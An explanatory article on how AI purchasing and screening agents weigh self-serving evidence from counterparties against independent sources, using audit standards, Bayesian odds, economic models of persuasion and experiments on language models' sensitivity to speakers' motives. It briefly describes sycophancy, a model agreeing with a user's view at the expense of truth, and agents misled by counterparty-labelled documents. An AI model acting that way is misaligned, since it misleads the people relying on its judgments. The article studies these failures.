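# Independent Corroboration and Counterparty-Supplied Evidence in AI Agent Reasoning

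## What independent corroboration and counterparty-supplied evidence are

Independent corroboration is support for a claim from a source that the claimant does not control and whose content does not derive from the claimant. Counterparty-supplied evidence is evidence that the other side of a transaction or decision wrote, selected, or could have altered before the decision-maker saw it. Auditors and banks have long given the two different weight. The difference now matters in AI too, because companies have begun to hand purchasing, screening and refund decisions to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools (such as a web search, a mailbox or a database) and acting on the results. Much of the evidence in this work comes from parties who gain if the agent believes it.

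Suppose an agent that buys equipment for a company is about to order electric heaters. The company allows the order only if the supplier holds a current safety certificate for them. The supplier has said in an email that it holds the certificate, and has sent a PDF of it. A reseller's web page repeats the claim. The agent can also search a public register kept by the body that issues the certificates.

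The supplier here is the counterparty, the other side of the transaction. Its email is a self-report, a party's account of its own identity, qualities or work. A coding agent's message that it has finished a job and all the tests pass is also a self-report. An interested party is anyone who gains or loses by what the agent concludes. The reseller is one because it earns money when the heaters have a good reputation, even though it is not a party to this sale. The register is an authoritative registry, a record kept by the body that issues or officially determines what is recorded. If the issuer withdrew the certificate last week, the register would show the withdrawal even though the supplier's PDF would be unchanged.

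Counterparty-supplied evidence is often true, and an agent that ignored all of it could hardly do business. The agent has to decide how much weight to give it. Discounting evidence means changing a belief less because of who supplied it. When a supplier emails evidence that it holds a certificate, the right discount depends on how likely a supplier without one would be to send the same email.

### How evidence loses its origin

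A language model works on one sequence of text, its context, which starts with the operator's instructions and the user's request. When the agent needs something from outside, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result, called a tool return, to the context. The supplier's email arrives as a tool return from the mailbox. The PDF arrives as text extracted by a program, the reseller's page through a search tool, and the register entry through a search tool or a database query. All four become text in the same context, a few paragraphs apart.

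Chat formats mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool. But the mark identifies only the tool, and a single search can return the issuer's page and the reseller's page under the same label. Finer labels, such as a sender's name or a page title, are themselves text that the counterparty may have chosen. A supplier can type "official register extract" at the top of its own document. Converting a PDF to plain text also removes any digital signature, which software can use to detect later changes to the file. The model can then learn the result of that check only if a program ran it before the conversion.

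The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, publishes a web version of its standard on audit evidence, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), that an AI tool converted from the original PDF. A notice above the text warns that no human verified the conversion and refers readers to the PDF for the official version. An agent that fetched the page would get wording that the FRC does not vouch for, even though it came from the FRC's own site. If the agent's fetching tool dropped the notice, the agent would have no sign of this.

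Evidence can also lose its provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it, during long tasks. Agents summarize their earlier work to save space, and one agent often passes its findings to another. "The supplier states that it holds a certificate and attached a PDF" easily becomes "Certificate: yes", and a model that reads only the shorter note cannot recover the provenance.

### Maker, deliverer and controller

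The "source" of a record can mean whoever made it, whoever delivered it to the agent, or whoever could have altered or selected it on the way. For the supplier's email, all three are the supplier, and for the register entry, all three are the issuer. For the certificate PDF and the reseller's page, the three are not all the same party.

| Evidence | Maker | Deliverer | Who could have altered or selected it |
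|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Certificate PDF | Issuer, if the document is genuine | Supplier | Supplier |
| Reseller's page | Reseller, from the supplier's text | Reseller's website | Reseller, and the supplier through the text it provided |
| Register entry | Issuer | Issuer's website | Issuer |

Suppose the agent also wants to know whether the supplier can finance a large order, and the supplier forwards a letter in which its bank confirms a healthy balance. The letter is genuine, and the bank that wrote it has no stake in the heater sale, but the supplier still had two ways to control what the agent saw. It could have edited the figure. It could also have selected a favorable letter, either by sending the one for an account in credit and withholding those for three overdrawn accounts, or by requesting it the day after a big customer paid. Writing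 to the bank directly prevents the supplier from editing the letter but still leaves room for some selection, because the supplier may decide which bank to name.

A genuine document can also be about the wrong thing. The certificate may cover a different heater, or belong to another company with a similar name. In *Distance from the Truth*, Lessard, Blackburn and three co-authors (2026) discuss this problem for payment companies that vet businesses wishing to take card payments. They describe a hijacked business, where someone presents a real registration and tax number without any proven right to act for the firm. They distinguish validating a document from verifying that the applicant is its rightful subject, following the identity-proofing model of the US standards agency NIST. All five work for ChainIT, which sells verification services, and the paper promotes its product, but these distinctions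 do not depend on the product.

The same paper gives a useful reason not to treat delivery as decisive. Lessard and colleagues decline to rank the forms in which evidence arrives, because a credential with the issuer's digital protection can have stronger integrity than a fresh web page that nobody has authenticated. That seems right. If the issuer signs its certificates cryptographically and the agent's software checks the signature, the supplier cannot alter a certificate undetected. But the supplier can still choose which certificate to send, and a valid signature on a certificate from last spring does not show whether the issuer has since withdrawn it.

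Independence therefore requires both that the supplier has no power over the source and that the source's content does not come from the supplier. Even if the supplier has no power over the reseller, the reseller's page is not independent, because its content comes from the supplier. A register that merely repeated what suppliers filed would fail for the same reason.

### How auditors and banks rank evidence

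An auditor is in much the same position as the purchasing agent, because much of the evidence for an opinion on a company's accounts comes from the company itself. Audit regulators have therefore set out which kinds of evidence are more reliable. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* considers who produced the evidence, who delivered it, and whether it could have been altered along the way. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is in general more reliable than evidence from internal company sources alone. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Original documents are more reliable than copies and digitised versions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion.

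Outside the United States, many auditors work under ISA 500, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) that national regulators adopt with their own changes. The UK version has nearly the same list but adds a preference for written over oral evidence. The FRC calls these generalisations and gives exceptions, such as that an independent source may not know the subject, or that an expert hired by the company's management may lack objectivity. The PCAOB's rule addresses the first exception by specifying a "knowledgeable" source.

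Paragraph .10A of PCAOB's standard covers cases like the bank letter, since companies routinely give auditors electronic documents that they received from outsiders. The auditor has to understand where the company got the information and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then test either whether the company modified it or the company's controls over those steps. The paragraph was adopted in June 2024 and applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* gives the example of a vendor's PDF invoice that the company uploads unchanged to its own files. The vendor remains the external source even though the company hands over the file, so the analysis separates who made a document from who delivered it. Paragraph .10A mainly addresses the risk that the company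 altered the document. An auditor who wants to avoid that risk can ask for a confirmation, a written reply that the bank sends directly to the auditor.

The *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of ISA 500 issued by the Irish Auditing & Accounting Supervisory Authority, addresses who could influence a source. Information that a body offers free to the public, or sells to a wide range of users, is less likely to be open to influence by any one of them. Auditors judge each piece of information separately, even when the same organisation supplies it. A firm that publishes regional property prices can be an external source for those prices, but it acts as a company's expert when the company commissions it to value the company's buildings. By the same reasoning, a testing laboratory's public register and a test report that a supplier paid it to write are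 different kinds of evidence, even though both come from the same laboratory.

Several other audit rules carry over to the heater order with little adjustment:

- More evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality, according to PCAOB. A supplier's email, brochure and product page together do not amount to a register entry.
- Asking company staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about a relevant part of the accounts.
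- Where two sources conflict, the auditor has to do the work needed to resolve the conflict.
- PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. If there are signs that a document may not be authentic, they have to change their procedures or add new ones.
- For information from a credible authoritative body, FRC allows a lighter check, such as comparing it with what the body has published on its website.

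Searching the issuer's register is an example of the last of these. It takes little effort and replaces trying to judge a PDF by how it looks.

The wording of ISA 500 may soon change. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board is taking comments until December 15, 2026, and aims for final standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its work plan (IAASB, 2026).

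Banks face the same difficulty when they take on customers. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering (FATF, 2012, last amended June 2026). Recommendation 10 requires financial institutions to verify a customer's identity with reliable, independent source documents, data or information. These can include documents that the customer hands over, such as a passport, which a government issued and designed to be hard to alter.

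A customer's document is a weak substitute for a direct check when one is available. Lessard and colleagues describe a payment company that takes a merchant's tax number from an uploaded form, although it is entitled to confirm the name and number with the US tax authority. That check would establish only that the name and number belong together, not who owns the business or who may sign for it.

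### Three ways to get the certificate wrong

Suppose the agent orders the heaters and the supplier turns out to have no certificate. At least three failures could have led to the order.

The agent may have mistakenly trusted the supplier's email as much as it would have trusted the same sentence from an inspector with no stake in the sale. To detect this, an experimenter has to keep the sentence the same and change only whether its source gains from it. An agent that accounts for the source's interest will change its belief less when the sentence comes from the supplier.

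Deferring to whatever is in the context is a different fault, because it does not depend on anyone's motive. The agent repeats "certified" because the word appeared in a tool return, and it would have repeated a clerk's typing error just as readily. Researchers can study this by planting a false value in a document or a search result. If nobody in the experiment stands to gain from the false value, the result measures how far a model trusts its inputs in general, not whether it discounts claims from interested parties.

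Alternatively, the agent may never have looked for a better source. It may have sensibly judged from the email that the certificate was 70% likely to be valid, then placed the order without searching the register that would have settled the question. An experiment can detect this failure only if the agent can consult the better source and the experimenter records whether it does, so the evidence can't all be supplied in the prompt.

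The remedies also differ. Clearly labeling who wrote what may help an agent that misjudges suppliers, but it doesn't help one that never opens the register. A fixed rule to search the register before every order works even for a model that can't reason about suppliers' motives, but it doesn't help with claims that no register covers, such as a promise to deliver by Friday.

Two terms from research on language models overlap with these failures. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view at the expense of truth. Context deference is a model's tendency to repeat the content of a supplied document or tool result, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. If the purchasing manager writes "I'm fairly sure they have the certificate" and the agent agrees although the register has no entry, that is sycophancy, and the error should disappear if the manager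 gives no opinion. If the manager has given no opinion and the agent repeats the PDF's claim despite having learned otherwise in training, that is context deference. Some reliance on context is unavoidable, because a model's training data can't show whether this supplier's certificate is valid today.

Both tendencies can occur without an interested party. The manager gains nothing from a false belief about the heaters, and a document can be wrong by accident. In customer service, however, the user is often the counterparty. A customer who writes that a parcel never arrived is expressing a view the model is inclined to agree with, and is also the one who receives the refund. If the agent pays out on a false claim, it may have been sycophantic or it may have given the customer's own report too much weight, and an observer can't tell which from the payment alone.

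## How much an interested party's word should count

Judging that an agent gave a customer's report too much weight requires some idea of the right weight. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in light of evidence, provides one. It requires estimates of how often the other party would produce this evidence if the claim were true and how often if it were false. Psychologists and economists who study persuasion can help with both estimates because they examine what people choose to say when they have something to gain.

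### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. If the agent thinks there is a 0.70 chance that the heater supplier holds a valid certificate, the odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33. Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose every supplier, certified or not, would email to say that it holds the certificate. The email then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's belief. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a signal neutral. An interest in the outcome matters because a party that gains from being believed has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, which pushes the ratio toward 1.

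Suppose that 70% of suppliers hold a certificate, that a certified supplier claims to hold it with probability 0.98, and that an uncertified one makes the same claim with probability 0.60. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.60, or 1.63. A supplier's claim therefore raises the odds that it is certified from 2.33 to 3.81, and the probability from 0.70 to 0.79. If the same claim came from an inspector with no stake in the sale, who would make it for only 5% of uncertified suppliers, the probability would rise to 0.98.

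After the supplier's claim, the agent could look further. The table starts from 0.79 in each row.

| What the agent finds next | Probability if certified | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer's register lists the supplier | 0.97 | 0.02 | 48.5 | 0.995 |
| The issuer's register does not list it | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| A register of suppliers' own declarations lists it | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.88 |
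| A reseller's page copies the claim | Same either way | Same either way | 1 | 0.79 |

The 0.03 allows for new certificates that the issuer has not yet posted, and the 0.02 for withdrawn ones that it has not yet removed. Half of the uncertified suppliers would enter themselves in the register of declarations, so a listing there is little better as evidence than a second email from the supplier, even if the register has an official name and a government web address.

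The figure of 0.60 is the hardest to estimate because it describes how often suppliers mislead. If it were 0.90, the email would raise the agent's belief only to 0.72, and if it were 0.30, to 0.88. But if the agent then finds a listing in the issuer's register, its belief rises above 0.99 in both cases, so an agent that can check the register has little need to estimate the supplier's honesty.

The 70% starting figure also has to describe suppliers in general. If the purchasing department counted only suppliers that claimed to be certified, the figure already reflects the claim, and multiplying by 1.63 would count the email twice.

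### When reports are independent

The agent can multiply the likelihood ratios for the email and the register only if the two are conditionally independent, meaning that if the agent already knew whether the supplier was certified, the email would not help it predict whether the register lists the supplier. This is plausible for the issuer's register because the issuer does not rely on the supplier's emails.

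It is doubtful that a supplier's entry in the register of declarations is independent of its email. A supplier that is willing to lie in an email is probably willing to lie on a form. Suppose every uncertified supplier that enters itself in the register would also make the claim by email. Then 83% (0.50/0.60) of the uncertified suppliers that email the claim also appear in the register, rather than 50%. The listing then raises the agent's belief from 0.79 to 0.82, instead of the 0.88 it would reach if the two were independent.

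The reseller's page is the extreme case, since a copy of the supplier's claim adds nothing to the email. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) makes the same distinction mathematically, treating a second signal of the same kind as redundant if it is perfectly correlated with the first, but not if it is an independent draw. An agent that treated each reseller's copy as a new claim, with its own ratio of 1.63, would give eight copies more weight than a listing in the issuer's register.

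In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann describe a second way that real independence helps. In their basic model, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable source reports at random, like a coin toss with some fixed bias. The person hearing the report does not know which kind of source it came from, and so learns about the fact and the source together.

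Suppose a former buyer complains that the heaters switch themselves off in cold rooms. Before the complaint, the agent thought there was a 10% chance that the heaters had this fault. It also thinks the buyer has a 60% chance of being reliable, and assumes that an unreliable buyer would make the complaint half the time. After the complaint, the chance that the fault is real rises to 31%. The agent's trust in the buyer should also fall from 60% to 23%, because the reported fault was improbable. If a second buyer with no connection to the first then reports the same fault, the chance that it is real rises to 64%, and trust in the first buyer recovers to 48%. If the second buyer only repeated the first one's review, neither figure would change.

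Neither buyer in this example has a stake. The coin toss represents carelessness or ignorance, which can cause errors in either direction. One can represent an interested party by setting the bias so that an unreliable source always makes the favorable claim. The supplier's 0.60 then means that six in ten uncertified suppliers would say yes regardless.

Independence can also be partial. Two unconnected laboratories may both test the same heater, chosen by the supplier. Their measurement errors are independent, but if the supplier chose an unusually good heater, both reports will be too favorable, and having a third laboratory test it would not help. An agent would do better with one report on a heater that someone other than the supplier took from ordinary stock.

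### Working out what a motivated speaker would say

The calculation so far took the supplier's 0.98 and 0.60 as given. A model by the psychologist Kerem Oktar and colleagues derives such figures from the speaker's motives. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this model and uses it as the standard for judging language models.

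The speaker in the model cares about two things: its own reward from what the listener does, and the listener's reward. A number λ between 0 and 1, the speaker's benevolence, sets the balance:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

A speaker with λ = 0 is purely selfish, and one with λ = 1 is purely altruistic. For each thing it could say, the speaker works out what a listener who took the words literally would do, and what joint reward would follow. It tends to choose the statement with the higher expected joint reward:

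probability of a statement ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward)

Here β is how consistently the speaker picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random. The real listener is less naive than the one the speaker imagines. It considers how probable the statement would be under each combination of facts and motives, weights these probabilities by its prior beliefs, and sums over whatever it does not know.

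In the heater example, the buyer gains 1 by ordering certified heaters and loses 1 by ordering uncertified ones. The supplier can claim certification or stay silent, and a literal listener orders only if it hears the claim. With β = 2 and the prior of 0.70, the model gives these results.

| Supplier's benevolence (λ) | Value of the sale to the supplier | Claims if certified | Claims if not | Belief after the claim |
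|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

A purely selfish supplier is as likely to claim it has a certificate when it doesn't as when it does, so its claim is no evidence that it has one. If the value of the sale triples, the same claim from a supplier that cares equally about both sides is also almost no evidence. An agent that does not know the supplier's character can still use the model. If it thinks the supplier is equally likely to be purely selfish or purely altruistic, it gets 0.80, the same as for a supplier with a benevolence of 0.5.

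*Under the Influence* (2026) cites work by Oktar and others suggesting that a Bayesian model of this kind best describes how people allow for an adviser's motives. Whether people should reason this way is a separate question. As a standard, the model is only as good as its assumptions about the speaker, and it leaves out competence. For example, a well-meaning supplier may not know that the issuer withdrew the certificate last week. Wu and colleagues say a complete standard would have to combine motive with competence.

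Another limit of the model is that it assumes the speaker expects to be taken literally. Suppliers expect buyers to be suspicious, and buyers know this. Economists have worked out what happens when both sides take this into account.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is free to make and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender who knows something that a receiver needs for a decision affecting them both. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would do better by changing its own. In equilibrium the sender never reports exactly what it knows. It divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true value falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the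 proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

For example, a heater's quality might be anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The buyer wants to estimate it correctly, and the supplier wants the buyer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The buyer can't believe exact figures, because the supplier would then add 0.1 to each of them. But the buyer can believe "basic" and "good" if they mean below 0.3 and above 0.3. The buyer then estimates 0.15 for a basic heater and 0.65 for a good one. A supplier whose heater is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two words. Suppliers with worse heaters prefer "basic", and those with better heaters prefer "good". If the supplier wanted the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, the buyer couldn't believe even these two words.

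The value of cheap talk depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe the two extremes. If interests coincide, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the receiver does no better than if the message had carried no information.

The certificate is a hard case because the supplier wants the order whether or not it is certified. If a particular wording made the agent more likely to order, every supplier would use it. In pure cheap talk, the claim would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, not 1.63.

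The ratio stays above 1 because suppliers usually have some reason not to lie. They may fear a lawsuit or the loss of a customer, or simply dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum, and most business claims fall somewhere between. It therefore helps an agent to ask what a particular supplier would lose by making a false claim. A manufacturer with a factory and a ten-year contract has much to lose, but a seller who has just opened an online account can easily abandon it, so for that seller the 0.60 may be close to 0.98.

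### Evidence a party can withhold but not fake

At the other end of the continuum, a party can keep quiet but cannot lie. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and any label has to be true. If a box has no label, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". A label saying "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Economists call this process unravelling: buyers assume the worst that fits the label, so the seller does best to state the full number.

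Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, who may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer suspects that whatever is missing is unfavorable, and this extreme scepticism forces the salesman to disclose everything. In Milgrom's model, however, the buyer can detect concealment, as if he could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

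He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable items that fit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a supplier has 40 customer ratings and the agent's form has room for five. If the supplier sends five ratings between 4.2 and 4.9, the agent should assume that the other 35 are 4.2 or lower, and not treat the five ratings' average of about 4.5 as typical.

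Similar reasoning explains how true evidence in favor of a claim can count against it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects that the speaker wants to persuade. If the speaker offers only weak evidence, the listener infers that the speaker probably had nothing stronger. Suppose the agent asks the heater supplier for the certificate and receives a favorable test report on last year's model instead. If 10% of certified suppliers and 60% of uncertified ones would respond this way, the report lowers the agent's belief that the supplier is certified from 0.70 to 0.28, even if the report is accurate.

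Agents should not always assume the worst about missing evidence. A seller of apples knows how many are in the box, but another supplier may have nothing to disclose. Following earlier work by the economist Ronald Dye, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) includes this possibility and gives a formula for what to believe after silence. The formula averages over suppliers that have no information and suppliers that are hiding bad news.

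Suppose that heaters score between 0 and 100 on an efficiency test, with all scores equally likely, and that half of suppliers have had the test done. Buyers cannot tell an untested supplier from one that is hiding its score. In equilibrium, tested suppliers publish scores above 41 and hide the rest, and a buyer should expect a silent supplier's heater to score 41 on average, which is below the overall average of 50 but far from zero. If nine in ten suppliers have had the test done, the figure falls to 24. The more certain an agent is that a supplier has the evidence, the less favorably it should interpret the supplier's silence.

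People are often not sceptical enough about what an interested party leaves out. Montero and Sheth (2019) report in *Naivety about hidden information* that receivers in earlier experiments made this mistake, and unravelling failed as a result.

The certificate PDF does not quite meet the conditions for unravelling, because the supplier could forge it. A certificate number that the agent can look up in the issuer's register comes much closer. Grossman shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when nobody can verify quality directly. A buyer can't easily judge a car's build quality but can tell when it breaks down. A full warranty against breakdown is expensive for a seller who knows the car is poor, so buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less. Similarly, the heater supplier could agree to refund the order and pay for removal if the certificate is invalid. A supplier that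 expected to pay would be reluctant to sign, so the agent learns more from the signed promise than from the email.

### When rival interests bring out the truth

Courts rely on opposing lawyers, who each want a particular result. An agent could similarly hear from a supplier's competitors. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when this works for information that the decision-maker can verify. A strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows what matters and what the parties want may not need competition between them, because scepticism alone can lead them to reveal all the relevant information. Competition is generally not enough for a decision-maker who is less sophisticated or less informed, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

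Gentzkow and Kamenica state that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. The heater supplier wants the agent to know if the certificate is valid, and a rival manufacturer wants the agent to know if it has been withdrawn. If both can point to the register, the agent will learn the truth without having to be clever. A second reseller of the same heaters would not help, because it would not want the agent to learn of a withdrawal either.

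An example from the same paper shows that competition between sellers does not guarantee this condition. Two drug companies each have a product with a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Each can reveal whether its own drug works for that patient or stay silent. Half of patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance that it works is above 50%. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, because most patients learn that the first drug won't work for them and many then buy the other. Each company sells more by staying silent whatever its rival does, so both stay silent. If each could also reveal the facts about the other's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium.

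More sources can leave the decision-maker worse off. Kartik and colleagues assume that each party has its own partial information, and that disclosing it has drawbacks, such as lawyers' fees or the loss of trade secrets. A party that expects others to move the decision-maker toward the truth anyway has less to gain from disclosing, so it discloses less. The information lost this way can outweigh what the new source adds, even when the two parties want opposite results. If concealment is penalized instead, for example because regulators fine companies that hide safety reports, each new source leads the others to disclose more. An agent's operator can encourage disclosure by making it easy and writing penalties for omissions into the contract.

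### The objection that this is ad hominem

A philosopher might object that discounting a claim because of the speaker's motive is an ad hominem fallacy, since it attacks the person instead of the argument. A supplier's wish to make a sale doesn't affect whether the certificate is valid.

The objection is right about arguments that the agent can check for itself. Suppose the supplier writes that four 500-watt heaters draw 2,000 watts and so will run on a circuit rated for 2,300. The agent can check the arithmetic, and the supplier's commission doesn't affect whether it is correct. But the agent has only the supplier's word that each heater draws 500 watts, and how much that word should count depends on whether the supplier would have given the same figure even if it were false. The supplier's motive therefore affects the likelihood ratio, as the inspector's lack of a stake did earlier.

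The objection is also right that a motive to make a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. If the supplier would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the agent should return to its starting figure of 0.70. Dropping to 0.40 because "they would say that" would be something like the fallacy. To go below 0.70, the agent needs a reason to think that an uncertified supplier would be more likely than a certified one to send this particular evidence, as with last year's test report.

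Ignoring interested parties altogether is also a mistake. Under the original figures, a certified supplier fails to claim certification only 2% of the time, compared with 40% for an uncertified one. If the supplier makes no claim, the agent's belief that it is certified should fall from 0.70 to 0.10, as low as after a claim that the issuer's register failed to confirm. An agent that disregarded everything from suppliers would miss this, and would also miss an admission that the certificate had lapsed, which a supplier has strong reason not to make.

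Blanket distrust is hard to correct, too, since an agent that has ruled out a source no longer learns from it. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) argues that, without constraints on how people judge reliability, they can reject testimony that is well grounded in reality and that an ideal reasoner would trust. It proposes consulting several different bodies of testimony and checking one's opinion of a source against its consistency, predictive accuracy and agreement with other sources.

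Ignoring what suppliers say would also change what they send. Milgrom notes that his sales game has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside as unnatural because a buyer who received precise, verifiable information would want to use it. The supplier's certificate number is precise and verifiable. It proves little on its own, since an uncertified supplier could also type a number, but the agent can use it to find the supplier's entry in the register.

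## Whether models allow for a speaker's motives

In three experiments, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models allow for a speaker's motives, starting with a guessing game and ending with real adverts. The models did well on the first two and badly on the third. In more recent studies, agents received advice or evidence before making a choice, and newer models still followed bad advice much of the time.

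### Advice and spied answers

The first experiment adapts a game that psychologists had used with people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue ones there are. Player 1 gets easy pictures, and Player 2 gets harder ones with the same answers. Player 2 makes a guess, then sees a number from Player 1 and may revise it. The number is either advice that Player 1 chose to send or Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 has "spied". In the cooperative version, both players earn money if either is right. In the competitive version, only the player with more right answers earns anything.

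GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played against a copy of itself. Like people, both models shifted their answers more toward answers they had spied on than toward advice. They also shifted more when the players' interests aligned than when those interests conflicted, and this difference was larger than in people.

The test of vigilance was easy because the instructions told Player 2 that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed the other player's real guess. The models did not have to work out that advice might mislead. The numbers could also differ between the two conditions, because Player 1 could send a false number as advice. The models may have moved less toward advice partly because some of it looked wrong.

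When the researchers asked the models to reason in writing before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), the models moved further toward the other player's number, whether it was advice or a spied answer. The extra reasoning did not make them more sceptical. In three of four cases, the models went more than 60% of the way, while people went 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward spied answers.

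### Sixteen speakers with different stakes

The second experiment comes closest to the clean test of discounting, because it keeps the recommendation the same and changes only who makes it and what they earn. In one scenario, a stranger, neighbor, close friend or romantic partner recommends a credit card and will receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. The model rates the quality of the offer from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 combinations of speaker and bonus. The other two scenarios involve doctors who take payments from a drug company and real estate agents who earn a commission.

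In separate conversations, the language model also rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much the payment would matter to the speaker. The researchers entered these ratings into the rational model of motivated advice described earlier, which predicts how much each recommendation should raise the listener's opinion of the offer. They calculated the correlation between these predictions and the language model's own ratings of the offer, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. They made the same comparison with ratings from people.

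| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

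The four large models at the top allowed for a speaker's motives much as people did. The small models in the last three rows did worse, as did o3-mini, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which their makers trained to reason at length before answering.

DeepSeek-R1's low average combines two very different results. Its correlation with the rational model was 0.793 when the prompt addressed it as the person hearing the recommendation, but −0.141 when a user described hearing the recommendation and asked for its opinion. An agent that buys on someone's behalf is closer to the second case. The researchers limited reasoning models to 750 tokens (word fragments) of output, which may have cut some reasoning short, but the limit was the same in both cases and would not by itself explain the difference.

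These correlations measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that wrongly believed strangers care deeply about its welfare, and trusted them accordingly, would still score well. They also don't measure the size of the discount. A model whose rating fell from 80 to 77 as the bonus rose from $0 to $1,000 could score as well as one whose rating fell from 80 to 20.

The experiment also made it easier for the models to account for the speakers' motives. Each prompt stated the speaker's payment in dollars, and all 16 speakers appeared in one conversation, which made their differences easy to notice. A purchasing agent usually reads one email from one supplier, and the email does not mention the salesperson's commission.

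All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the weak results for early reasoning models in particular may not hold for current ones.

### Sponsored videos

The third experiment used 300 sponsor messages from YouTube videos, with brand names removed so that the models could not rely on prior information about a product. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B each message with the video's title and the channel's name and description. The models rated the product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. As before, the researchers checked whether the product ratings followed from the other two ratings.

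The models hardly allowed for a speaker's motives. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model ranged from −0.011 to 0.190. GPT-4o's correlation, which had averaged 0.911 with the 16 speakers, was at most 0.121.

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in eight. The largest rise was for GPT-4o, from −0.006 to 0.312. Two other wordings, one about the speaker's goals and one about possible bias, generally helped GPT-4o less. Even with the best prompt, the correlations were still far below those for the 16 speakers.

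Part of the fall on real adverts probably comes from the test, so the fall alone does not show that the models stopped discounting. The 16 speakers all recommended the same thing, so a model could judge only the speaker. The 300 adverts were for different products, and a model could reasonably rate a language course above a mobile game for reasons unrelated to the YouTuber's motives. That difference would count as an error when compared with the rational model. Every YouTuber was also taking a sponsor's money, whereas some of the 16 speakers earned nothing, and a narrower range of incentives tends to lower a correlation. Wu and colleagues accept that the models may have considered how much the speaker knew, which the rational model leaves out. They did not report how people would rate the same adverts, so it is unclear how far the models fell below human performance.

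The improvement from the added sentence is harder to dismiss, because the adverts and the scoring were the same with and without it. The models must have had some ability to consider motives but did not use it by default.

### Advisers with hidden aims

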